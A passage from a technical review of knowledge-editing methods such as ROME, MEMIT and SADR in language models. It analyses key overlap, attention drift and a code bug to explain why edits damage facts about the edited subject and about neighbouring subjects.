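| Barabási–Albert, 12 | 98.8 | 72.3 | 24.8 | 99.93 |
| Barabási–Albert, 24 | 95.1 | 75.9 | 16.5 | 99.80 |

Almost all facts about other subjects survived, even when they shared the edited relation. Only 17% to 57% of the facts that shared the edited subject survived. ROME produces the same imbalance in real models, but the imbalance is more extreme here and gets worse with depth.

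Most of the damaged answers changed to a third entity rather than to the edit's new object. In the 12-layer Barabási–Albert model, the original object was still more probable than the new one for 82% of the facts about the edited subject, but it was the top answer for only 25%. The top answer was therefore neither object for at least 57% of these facts.

### Nearly equal pushes, very unequal damage

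Because ROME's change has rank one, it can be written as $\sigma uv^{T}$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1. It changes the output for any key $k$ by

$$\sigma uv^{T}k = m\,u, \qquad m = \sigma\, v\cdot k$$

Takahashi and colleagues call the size of the push that a fact receives its update magnitude, $m$. Facts about the edited subject get the full push, so we can estimate key overlap by dividing the average $m$ for facts that share only the relation with the edited fact by the average $m$ for facts that share the subject.

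| Graph and layers | Average push, same subject | Average push, same relation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 6 | 19.2 | 3.8 | 0.20 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 12 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 0.63 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 24 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 0.77 |
| Barabási–Albert, 6 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 0.48 |
| Barabási–Albert, 12 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.66 |
| Barabási–Albert, 24 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 0.80 |

In all six models, facts that shared the edited fact's subject got a larger push than facts that shared only its relation. Takahashi and colleagues take this as evidence for why ROME damages them more. The evidence is convincing in the 6-layer Erdős–Rényi model, where the push was five times as large. It is much less convincing in the 24-layer Barabási–Albert model, where facts that shared only the relation got 80% as large a push, but the edits spoiled just 0.2% of them, compared with 83.5% of facts that shared the subject.

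Overlap alone does not seem to determine the damage, because losses among the facts that shared only the relation did not rise sharply as the ratio rose from 0.20 to 0.80. In the Erdős–Rényi models, the share lost rose only from 0.04% to 0.25% and then 0.95%. The Barabási–Albert models show no clear trend.

Weak pushes leave answers unchanged, so damage need not be proportional to the push. But a threshold could explain the 24-layer Barabási–Albert result by itself only if almost no facts broke under an average push of 4.7 and most broke under an average push of 5.9. That would be a big coincidence, although individual pushes may vary widely around these averages.

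The direction of the change is a more plausible explanation. ROME fits its change to the edited subject's vector, and the later layers may respond differently when another subject's vector gets most of the same change. Results for reworded relations show how much the later layers matter. When the prompt uses another name for the edited relation, the meaning is the same and the subject's key is unchanged, so the overlap is exactly 1. But the 24-layer Erdős–Rényi model gave the new object in only 17.3% of these cases.

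The choice of layer may strengthen this effect. ROME edits real models in a middle layer, after earlier layers have gathered information about the subject. In the first layer, the subject's vector probably does little more than identify the subject, and later layers still have to retrieve the facts. An edit there could change the vector so that it no longer matches any known subject. That would explain why so many answers about the edited subject changed to a third entity, but Takahashi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

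The ratio also might not measure overlap between subjects' keys. Takahashi and colleagues don't specify whether they took the keys from the subject token or the relation token, and the edited matrix processes both. If they used the relation token, the high ratios would be weaker evidence against the shared-key explanation, although the failures on reworded relations would still show that equal overlap doesn't guarantee an equal effect.

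### Which facts about the edited subject break

Facts about the edited subject all have a key overlap of 1, so overlap can't predict which of them will be damaged. Takahashi and colleagues compared the damaged facts with the undamaged ones on three properties. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for each, which measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are completely separate.

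| Graph and layers | Relation similarity | Object density | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 6 | 0.34 | 0.06 (reversed) | 0.25 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 12 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 24 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Barabási–Albert, 6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Barabási–Albert, 12 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Barabási–Albert, 24 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Relation similarity compares the vector for a fact's relation with the vector for the edited relation. In every model, facts with more similar relations were more likely to break. In the 6-layer Erdős–Rényi model, the average similarity was 0.59 for broken facts and 0.49 for surviving ones. This makes sense if the later layers use similar parts of the subject's vector to answer similar questions, since a push that changes one answer would then tend to change the other. ROME's results on GPT-J show the same pattern, with more damage to more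 closely related attributes. But the similarity values of broken and surviving facts overlap heavily, so they would be poor predictors of whether any one fact will break.

Object density measures how crowded the region around a fact's final vector is, based on the distance to its ten nearest neighbours. In a crowded region, a small shift might change one object into another. Takahashi and colleagues' figures hardly support their conclusion that broken facts consistently lie in denser regions. The difference in density between broken and surviving facts is very small in most of the models, and in the 6-layer Erdős–Rényi model the surviving facts are in slightly denser regions. Only the 24-layer Barabási–Albert model shows a substantial difference, with average densities of 0.48 for broken facts and 0.40 for surviving ones.

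Distortion separates the two groups best in five of the six models. It is the distance that a fact's final vector moves because of the edit, divided by the distance that the subject's vector moves in the first layer:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{pre}}(s,r) - h_{\text{post}}(s,r)\rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{pre}}(s) - h_{\text{post}}(s)\rVert}$$

This measure describes the damage more than it predicts it. The denominator is the same for every fact about the edited subject, so for any one edit the measure ranks those facts by how far their final vectors moved. The vectors probably moved further for facts whose answers changed. To make the measure a predictor, one could apply a small test push before the edit and see how much the later layers amplify it for each fact.

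The distortion figures are still useful for comparing models. On average, the final vector moved 1.1 to 1.6 times as far as the subject's vector in the 6-layer models and 3.2 to 4.3 times as far in the 24-layer models. Greater amplification may help explain why the deeper models lost more facts about the edited subject, although longer final vectors in deeper models could also raise these ratios.

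### Which edits do the most damage

Takahashi and colleagues also looked for properties of the edited subject that go with greater damage, measured as the drop in the model's accuracy after the edit. In the Barabási–Albert models, the drop correlated strongly with the subject's number of links, with rank correlations of 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 for 6, 12 and 24 layers. In the Erdős–Rényi models, where subjects differ less in their number of links, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.33.

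Much of this correlation may arise because nearly all the damage falls on facts about the edited subject, so editing a subject with more facts puts more answers at risk. If every edit spoiled three quarters of a subject's other facts, a subject with 40 of them would lose 30 and a subject with 4 would lose 3, even though the facts about both were equally fragile. Comparing the share of facts lost per subject would show whether individual facts about well-connected subjects are also more fragile.

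The other property was edit intensity, the distance that the edit moves the subject's own vector. Since the edited key has an overlap of 1, this distance is essentially the length of the full push. The overlap formula implies that a longer push disturbs every fact more, and damage increased with edit intensity in five of the six models. The correlations were about 0.3 in the Erdős–Rényi models and 0.64 and 0.71 in the two smaller Barabási–Albert models. The 24-layer Barabási–Albert model, which lost the most facts, showed almost no correlation (−0.05).

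These results come from one editing method and very simple models. At GPT-2's standard sizes, keys have at least 3,072 entries, so the keys for all 1,000 entity names could have been at right angles to each other. A real model has to fit far more subjects into a similar number of dimensions. Real names also often have several tokens, which the model must combine to identify the subject. By the middle layers, the resulting key may reflect the subject's type as well as its identity. Different subjects' keys may therefore be more alike in real models than in these simple ones.

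## How are the keys of different subjects arranged?

In GPT-2 XL, the overlap between an edited subject's key and other keys is typically only about 1/80. In measurements of real models, most overlaps are tiny, but a few are close to 1.

### Many tiny overlaps and a few large ones

Hu and colleagues measured key overlaps in eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. They randomly chose 128 CounterFact facts that every model completed correctly and recorded the key at the last subject token in each layer. They then calculated the overlap for every pair of different facts, treating each fact in turn as the edited one, which gave 16,256 overlaps per layer.

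In all the models, the overlaps clustered around zero, but large values were much more common than in a normal distribution. The distribution's shape had stopped changing by the time the sample reached 128 facts.

The overlaps centre on zero partly because of whitening. When keys come from the same kind of text as $C$, whitening shrinks whatever they have in common, so the average overlap of two random keys can't be far above $1/N$. But $C$ comes from every kind of token, while these 128 keys all come from the ends of names, so a feature found only there could still have moved the centre above zero. Since the centre stayed close to zero, any such feature must be weak.

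Park and colleagues found a hint that keys at the last token of a name share a component. They ran Llama-3 on text about unedited subjects before and after editing, and its vectors generally changed most at that token, such as "ner" in "Donner". But these keys may just be longer than other keys, which would also make any edit affect them more.

The tail matters because a few large overlaps can change answers even when the root-mean-square overlap is small. In an invented example, a model has 10,000 other keys with a root-mean-square overlap of 1/80, and an answer changes only if the overlap exceeds 0.5. If every overlap is 1/80 in size, no answer changes. If four overlaps are 0.6 and the other 9,996 are about 0.0035, the root-mean-square is the same but four answers change, and the other keys are disturbed less than a third as much as in the first case.

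The benchmark results fit this pattern, since few answers changed after a single ROME edit. But subjects that share an original object probably have positive overlaps on average, which a random sample of facts can't show. If neighbours' overlaps were centred on zero, an edit would strengthen the original object's lead about as often as it weakened it, and ROME reduced the average lead. Average leads don't show whether most neighbours moved a little or a few moved a lot.

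### Pairs with almost the same key

Hu and colleagues list the 20 largest overlaps in layer 0, the first layer, for each of four models. The table shows some of these, using the larger value where a pair is listed in both directions. A "≤" means the pair wasn't in that model's top 20, so its overlap is at most the lowest of those 20 values.

| Pair of subjects | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
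|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Pierre Trabaud, Patrick Rambaud | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1, Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Internet Explorer 5, Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 | 0.71 | 0.68 | ≤ 0.07 |
| Windows 2000, Honda S2000 | ≤ 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

An edit to one subject can affect a second subject more than an edit to the second would affect the first, because the overlap between their keys is divided by the squared length of the edited key. In GPT-2 Small, 98% of an edit to Mayakovsky would carry over to Bukovsky, but 87% of an edit to Bukovsky would carry over to Mayakovsky.

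Pairs of subjects with large overlaps seem to have them because their names end in the same token. This is a simpler explanation than that of Hu and colleagues, who conclude that such pairs are closely related in meaning. In GPT-J, Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1 have an overlap of 1, while two versions of Internet Explorer, which are more closely related, have almost no overlap.

In layer 0 of GPT-J, names with the same last token must have identical keys. The model feeds the same input to attention and to the feed-forward layer, and it adds no information about position to that input, so the key depends only on the last token. GPT-J's list contains seven pairs with an overlap of 1.00, and both names in each pair end the same way. One of the seven is the University of Washington paired with itself, because two of the 128 facts are about it. The next overlap on the list is 0.13.

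In the GPT-2 models, attention comes before the feed-forward layer, so the key can also reflect earlier parts of the name. This would explain why overlaps in these models are slightly below 1 for names with the same ending and well above zero for the two browsers.

Hu and colleagues predict that editing a model to give French as Mayakovsky's native language would also make it give French as Bukovsky's, but they don't report making the edit. The prediction applies only to an edit in layer 0, whereas editing methods normally change later layers. They note that in other layers, the keys of other pairs of subjects have large overlaps.

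### How the pattern changes with depth and size

To compare layers and models, Hu and colleagues used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. For overlaps $p$ with mean $\bar{p}$, it is

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of } (p-\bar{p})^4}{\big(\text{average of } (p-\bar{p})^2\big)^2}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis tended to be higher in larger models and in earlier layers. Hu and colleagues take high kurtosis as a sign of weaker superposition because it means more of the overlaps are close to zero.

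However, kurtosis can also rise when the large overlaps stay the same. Suppose that 14 of the 16,256 overlaps are 1 and the rest are random, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of entries in a key. The kurtosis would be about 600 with GPT-2 Small's 3,072-entry keys and about 1,000 with GPT-J's 16,384-entry keys, but an edit would still affect the same 14 cases in full. A larger model may therefore protect most subjects better without helping those whose keys nearly coincide. The larger model wasn't better protected in the 2022 benchmark results, where ROME lowered the Neighborhood Score more on GPT-J than on the smaller GPT-2 XL.

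Hu and colleagues attribute the change with depth to the kind of feature each layer represents. Early layers represent common surface features, and later layers represent rarer features of meaning, which a model can pack more tightly. Name endings may also contribute. If a key mostly reflects the last token of a name, its overlap with another name's key is close to 1 when the tokens match and close to 0 when they don't. In later layers, keys contain more information about the subject, so they can be partly similar.

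Even without whitening, the keys of different subjects are often nearly at right angles in the layers that editing methods change. In their study of merged values, Liu and colleagues found average cosine similarities of 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. Hu and colleagues did not find this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's unwhitened keys, but they looked at the last layer.

Liu and colleagues argue from this that whitening is unnecessary. When they replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, their method's specificity on S²RKE was 71.9, compared with 72.8 for MEMIT. But that test uses unrelated facts, which an edit would rarely disturb even without whitening. A few pairs of keys could also be very similar even though the average similarity is near zero.

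### Searching 80 million tokens for similar keys

Yan and colleagues searched directly for the keys most similar to those of CounterFact subjects. They ran LLaMA-2 on about 80 million tokens from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compared the key at each token with the subjects' keys. They excluded matches whose preceding text contained the subject's own token and kept the ten closest for each subject.

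The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", the first name of another basketball player, Kobe Bryant. The closest match for the footballer Emmitt Smith was a passage listing baseball pitchers, and the closest for the BMW Z3 was one ending in "The Toyota Celica". Each match is related in meaning to its subject but has no obvious words in common with it.

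The scores are hard to interpret because they are raw products, $k^TC^{-1}k_*$. Jordan's match scored 3,898.8 and Smith's 8,469.9. To convert a score to an overlap, we have to divide it by the edited key's own score, $k_*^TC^{-1}k_*$, which Yan and colleagues don't give for these subjects. If $C$ is the average of $kk^T$, a key's own score averages $N$, which is 11,008 for LLaMA-2-7B. If these subjects' keys have typical length, the overlaps would be about 0.35 for Jordan's match and 0.77 for Smith's. These are rough estimates, but overlaps of that size could change an answer.

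Since these are the best of 80 million candidates, some high scores would arise by chance. Under the same assumptions, scores for random keys would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{11008} \approx 105$, and if they were normally distributed, the highest of 80 million would be around 600. Jordan's match scored more than six times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The search is good evidence that the scores have a heavy tail, but not of how often an edit would encounter such a key, because ten matches in 80 million tokens is one in eight million.

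Yan and colleagues say it would be "definitely unreasonable" for an edit to Jordan to affect Kobe, but they don't report an edit that did. The match is at the token "Kobe", whereas the last subject token in a question about Kobe Bryant is "Bryant". The passage's earlier words about basketball, which a short question wouldn't contain, may also have contributed to the similarity. In their general tests on LLaMA-2-7B, single ROME edits left 96.1% of related facts intact, though these tests didn't target the closest matches.

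Liu and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" in Qwen2.5-7B, far above the average of 0.04. After they edited the model to answer that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also named Musk when asked who released the iPhone 11. This happened both with MEMIT-Merge, which uses whitening, and with their own method, which doesn't. Although this is a single example, it is direct evidence that an edit can spread between different subjects with unusually similar keys.

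Protecting a very similar subject requires a larger change to the weights. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for an edit that changes the output for key $k$ by $r$ and leaves the output for a neighbour exactly as it was. If the two keys have a cosine similarity of $d$, the weight change $\Delta$ must satisfy

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \;\geq\; \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert k\rVert\sqrt{1-d^2}}$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the most that $\Delta$ can stretch any vector. For $d = 0.5$, the minimum is only 15% higher than for keys at right angles. For $d = 0.95$, it is 3.2 times as high, and a larger weight change can disturb other keys more.

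Very similar vectors also form groups. Baser and colleagues linked every pair of facts whose internal vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7, then used a standard algorithm to find densely connected clusters. GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3 all had clusters of more than 50 facts. An edit to one fact in such a cluster would have to leave many facts with similar vectors unchanged.

### Names, types and topics

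Two subjects could have similar keys because their names share pieces, because they are the same type of thing, or because they share a topic. All three are true of the two iPhones, so we can't tell from their similarity which one matters. The GPT-J results isolate the effect of the name, but only in layer 0. The matches for Michael Jordan and the BMW Z3 suggest that type or topic matters by the layers where edits happen.

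*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* separates names from meaning more carefully, although it studies ordinary training instead of ROME-style edits. The experiment taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

With the realistic names, accuracy on held-out facts the model already knew fell by 39 percentage points after the model learned a million new facts. With random identifiers, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, however many facts the model learned. In a smaller test with 10,000 new facts, forgetting increased steadily with the overlap between new and old keys in the original model.

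The invented places had no history or topic, so the form of a name can be enough to cause interference. The same relation and the same kind of answer were not enough, because the facts with random identifiers had both. But "Bergadena" also looks like the name of a town, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharing pieces of a name from the effect of sharing a type.

Other evidence shows that keys don't simply follow spelling. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) compares different ways of splitting the same prompt into tokens. The letters are identical, but the model doesn't always recall the same fact. Similarity between the model's internal vectors predicted whether it would, scoring 0.68 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of differing tokens was a worse predictor on every dataset.

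The wording around the name also has a modest effect on how far an edit spreads. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used AlphaEdit to make CounterFact edits and then asked the model about other subjects. Its top answer changed in 56.6% of cases when the question reused the edit's wording with a different name, and in 49.3% when they asked about those same subjects in very different wording.

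Rizwan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify a token from its vector in each layer. This was hardest in roughly the middle half of the network, close to where ROME edits GPT-2 XL. In those same layers, the models most often treated sentences as similar because they shared words, even when their meanings differed. So wording still has an influence where the exact token is hard to identify. These tests used vectors for whole sentences, so the results may not apply to subject keys.

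None of these experiments varies name, type and topic separately at the layer an edit changes. One could compare Michael Jordan the basketball player with the actor Michael B. Jordan, who has nearly the same name, and with basketball players who have different names. Measuring how much their keys overlap and then making the edits would also show whether overlaps with different causes do equal damage.

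### The first word of a text

A subject's key can also depend on where the subject appears in the text. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a one-token name at the start of a text has a key almost unrelated to its key anywhere else. Because of this and an inconsistency in ROME's published code, some single edits left the model unable to produce sensible text.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of ROME*, independently traced these failures to the same cause. ROME's formula requires the averaged key $k_*$ throughout. The code used it in some places and the key of the prompt without an opening, $k_\circ$, in others:

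$$W' - W = (v_* - Wk_\circ)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_\circ}$$

Another key $k$ then receives this share of the change:

$$\frac{k^{T}C^{-1}k_*}{k_\circ^{T}C^{-1}k_*} = \frac{\text{overlap of } k \text{ with } k_*}{\text{overlap of } k_\circ \text{ with } k_*}$$

The code therefore divides every other key's normal share by the overlap between the subject's two keys. If that overlap is 0.8, every other key gets 1.25 times its normal share. If that overlap is close to zero, even keys with tiny overlaps get very large changes.

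Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the edits that ruined GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had single-token subjects at the start of the prompt. For these edits to GPT-2 XL, the denominator $k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_\circ$ averaged 0.04 in size, compared with 9.60 for ordinary edits. Both numbers depend on how the code scales the vectors, but their ratio means that the division made these edits about 240 times as large. The highest perplexity after such an edit was 26,085, compared with 69 for the unedited model. Using the averaged key throughout lowered the highest perplexity to 71.

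Several checks indicate that the problem comes from a name being first in the text, rather than from the name itself. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the same names, the names' keys looked ordinary. The first tokens of ordinary prompts had the same unusual keys. Llama-2 normally adds a special token before every text, so a name never comes first, but removing that token made Llama-2 fail on the same edits. A first token can attend only to itself, which may be why its key is so different. In the encoder of T5, another language model, every token can attend to every other, and the keys of first tokens looked like the rest.

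Yang and colleagues show this difference in two-dimensional plots, which don't preserve distances reliably. The small denominators are better evidence, because they mean that, after whitening, a name's key at the start of a text is almost at right angles to its own averaged key. The keys of two different people, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, are far more similar in layer 0 than the keys of one of these names in two positions.

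Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse, but the edit then usually fails when the subject comes first in the prompt. It succeeded in only 5% of these cases on GPT-2 XL and 31% on GPT-J. Adding random text before the test prompt raised both figures to 100%.

Gupta and colleagues found ruinous edits with CounterFact but not with zsRE. They did not determine why, but one difference they mention is that zsRE's prompts are questions. Questions rarely start with their subject, so this difference would fit Yang and colleagues' explanation.

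The inconsistent code also made ordinary edits less precise. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-J with the original code and with two corrected versions, one using the averaged key throughout and the other the unaveraged key. The Neighborhood Score rose from 75.8 with the original code to 80.6 with the averaged key and 80.0 with the unaveraged key. Success on rephrased prompts also rose, from 96.3% to 99.1% and 97.0% respectively, so the improvement didn't come from weaker edits.

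Some of the damage to similar subjects in tests of the original code therefore came from a programming error, not from the arrangement of the keys. Gupta and colleagues don't give a score for unedited GPT-J, but if it would score about 83 on their sample, as it did in Meng and colleagues' tests, the error accounts for about two thirds of the drop after editing.

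## Why does mentioning the edited subject spoil unrelated answers?

An edit can also change answers about unrelated subjects if the text mentions the edited subject first. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 Medium place the Louvre in Rome. When a text mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model continued with "Rome". The mention also raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". The researchers call such associations "loud facts". A politician and a museum are unlikely to have similar keys, so key overlap is a poor explanation for this damage, and the main alternative explanation is attention.

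### Putting the edit before the question

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+ to measure this effect. It puts a statement of the edited fact before each of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. For an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, one prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the Neighborhood Score, in percent, with and without the added sentence.

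| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unedited | 75 | 46 |
| ROME | 72 | 11 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 52 | 21 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |

The extra sentence lowers the score even without an edit, by 20 points on GPT-J. This is probably because the sentence ends with the new object, and language models tend to repeat words they have just read. Only the rest of the drop is due to the edit. With the sentence in front, ROME scored 30 points below the unedited GPT-J, MEMIT 23 and constrained fine-tuning 9. Without it, none of the three scored more than 4 points below.

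Neighborhood KL avoids this problem because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt. On GPT-J, adding the sentence multiplied the divergence by 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but only by 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. Constrained fine-tuning also made weaker edits, which succeeded on fewer than half of reworded prompts.

Larger models seem to resist the effect better in these results, but the trend doesn't hold in a similar test on newer and larger models. In these results, ROME kept 24% of the unedited score on GPT-2 Medium, 27% on GPT-2 XL and 52% on GPT-J. In the other test, from *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), ROME kept 81% of the score on Llama-3-8B and only 15% on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

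### How later tokens read an edited vector

The sentence about Darrieux contains the edited subject, so the model looks up the edited key and adds the full push $\delta$ to the vector at "Darrieux". Every later token can read that vector through attention, including the token where the model answers the question about Montesquieu. The edit can therefore affect that answer even if his key doesn't overlap with hers.

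Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head gives every available token $i$ a score $s_i$, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the tokens' vectors $h_i$:

$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i\,B h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $B$ is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. (Attention has its own keys and values, which are separate from ROME's.) Changing the subject's vector changes the content that the head reads from that token. It also changes the token's score, which alters the weights of all the tokens. This change in the weights is called attention drift.

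In an invented example, a head gives the edited subject a weight of 0.1, and the edit raises the subject's score by 3. The new weight is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{3}}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{3}} \approx 0.69$$

The head now passes on about seven times as much of the push as it would with the old weight. The other tokens' combined weight falls from 0.9 to 0.31, so the head also passes on less information about Montesquieu.

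### Tracing the damage through GPT-J

Wang and colleagues tested whether attention drift causes this kind of damage, using two scores and 1,683 edits from CounterFact and a similar dataset. The Distract Neighborhood Score works like CounterFact+. For the Relation Score, they asked the model about another attribute of the edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's colour after an edit to its location, and counted how often it gave the true answer a higher probability than the new object. They used GPT-4 to remove questions whose answers the edit might reasonably change. For example, changing the chemist Carl Bosch's citizenship to Canadian could affect his birthplace, but not his gender.

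On GPT-J, ROME lowered the Distract Neighborhood Score from 62.0 to 30.4 and the Relation Score from 79.7 to 11.9. When asked about the subject's other attributes, the edited model gave the new object an average probability of 48.4% and the right answer 3.3%.

The Relation Score is much lower than the R-Specificity of 48.5 that Liu and colleagues found for ROME on the same model. One likely reason is that R-Specificity uses the unedited model's top answer as its reference, while the Relation Score uses the true answer. Unedited GPT-J gave the true answer an average probability of only 8.8%, so a new object can easily become more probable than it.

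Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, found almost the same pattern on GPT-J with a separate benchmark, EVOKE. They measured how often the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new object. After ROME edits, this share fell only from 84.3% to 79.6% for questions about other subjects, but from 64.8% to 32.6% when such questions came with a distracting sentence. For questions about the edited subject's other attributes, it fell from 80.4% to 6.8%.

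Mentioning the edited subject doesn't spoil answers to every kind of question. Wang and colleagues also put the edited sentence before multiple-choice questions that test common sense. GPT-J's accuracy was 74.1% before editing and 74.4% after ROME, while GPT-NeoX's fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. The damage may be greatest when the new object is a possible answer, as it is in the neighbourhood prompts.

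To find where the damage arises, Wang and colleagues ran the unedited GPT-J on prompts with the distracting sentence and replaced some of its outputs with the edited model's, for one token and six layers at a time. The complete edit lowered the right answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Copying only feed-forward outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, mainly near the edited layer. Copying only attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74 points, mainly at the last token of the prompt in the middle and upper layers.

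The two figures add up to more than the total, so they can't be separate contributions. They fit two steps of one process, in which the edited layer changes the subject's vector and attention later carries the change to the end of the prompt. But this experiment doesn't show that the attention weights matter, because changing the subject's vector changes the attention output even when the weights stay the same.

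Wang and colleagues therefore measured how far the last token's attention weights had moved for each prompt, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over heads and layers. This drift correlated with the new object's probability at 0.49 for prompts with the distracting sentence and 0.62 for questions about other attributes, so it accounts for about 24% and 38% of the variation in that probability.

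Drift predicted the wrong answer much better than did the distance that the edit moved the subject's vector, which had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.31. This makes it less likely that a stronger edit increased both the drift and the wrong answer without one causing the other. Drift towards the edited subject also seems to matter more than other drift. Drift towards the subject's last token, in whichever head drifted most, correlated with the wrong answer at 0.55 and 0.53, compared with 0.49 and 0.42 for drift involving the other tokens.

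### Restoring the old attention weights

In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. The edited vector stayed in place, so the heads read the new content with the old weights. Doing this in the middle and upper layers reduced the new object's probability by a relative 54.0% on prompts with the distracting sentence and 89.6% on questions about other attributes. Restoring only one number per head, the attention score from the prompt's last token to the edited subject's last token, had nearly the same effect.

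This is good evidence that attention drift causes much of the damage. The right answer's probability also rose, by 28.6% with the distracting sentence and by 739.2% on questions about the subject's other attributes. The second figure is hard to interpret because applying it to the average of 3.3% would give about 28%, three times the unedited model's average. The test may have used a different sample of questions.

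Restoring the weights might also stop the edit from working on the question it was meant to change. If it did, the test would show that attention carries the edited answer, but not that an edit could work without the drift.

### Editing with less drift

Wang and colleagues' own method, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), addresses this by limiting the drift while ROME chooses its value. It adds a third term to ROME's objective:

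$$L_{\text{drift}}(z) = \underset{j}{\text{average}}\;\sum_{(l,h)\,\in\,H} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\alpha_{l,h}(x_j+p)\,\big\|\,\alpha^{z}_{l,h}(x_j+p)\big)$$

Here $\alpha_{l,h}$ contains the last token's attention weights in head $h$ of layer $l$ before the edit, and $\alpha^{z}_{l,h}$ contains the same weights when the edited layer outputs the candidate value $z$. The edit's prompt is $p$, and the $x_j$ are random openings. The sum covers only the heads in $H$, which now attend to the subject more strongly than any head in that layer did before the edit. Restricting every head worked less well, so some drift in attention seems harmless or even useful.

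The table gives the results in percent.

| Model and method | Generality | Neighborhood Score | Distract Neighborhood Score | Relation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 17.7 | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| ROME with SADR | 96.4 | 80.9 | 49.4 | 27.8 |
| MEMIT | 95.5 | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| MEMIT with SADR | 93.2 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 9.5 | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
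| ROME | 99.5 | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| ROME with SADR | 96.9 | 83.2 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 17.6 | 80.6 | 58.3 | 83.8 |
| ROME | 98.8 | 72.7 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| ROME with SADR | 96.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 34.9 |

Most edits still worked, so an edit can succeed without all of the drift that ROME produces. But the edits were weaker, and a weaker edit would do less damage anyway. On GPT-J, the new object's average probability on reworded prompts fell from 77% to 54%. To check whether this explained the reduced damage, Wang and colleagues weakened ordinary ROME edits in other ways, such as taking fewer optimisation steps or increasing the "is a" penalty. SADR did less damage than these edits at the same level of success.

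SADR recovered 52% to 60% of what the three models had lost to ROME on the Distract Neighborhood Score, but only 23% to 29% of the loss on the Relation Score, even though restoring the old attention weights had helped more with other attributes. One reason may be that SADR limits drift only on the edit's own prompt. An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location could satisfy the new term and still draw too much attention when the question is about the tower's colour. Wang and colleagues also suggest that edits may erase or obscure some of the subject's other attributes, which no change to the attention weights would restore.

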